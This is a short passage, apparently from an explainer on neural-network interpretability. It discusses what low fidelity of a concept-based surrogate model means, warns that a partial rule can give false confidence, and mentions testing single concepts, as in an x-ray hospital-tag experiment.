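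If fidelity stays low after the team has improved the probes, added concepts and tried a more flexible q, the network probably depends on something the vocabulary can't express. A simple rule that covers only part of the network's behaviour could then give false confidence. The team can still test individual concepts without a surrogate, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they added a hospital tag to x-rays.
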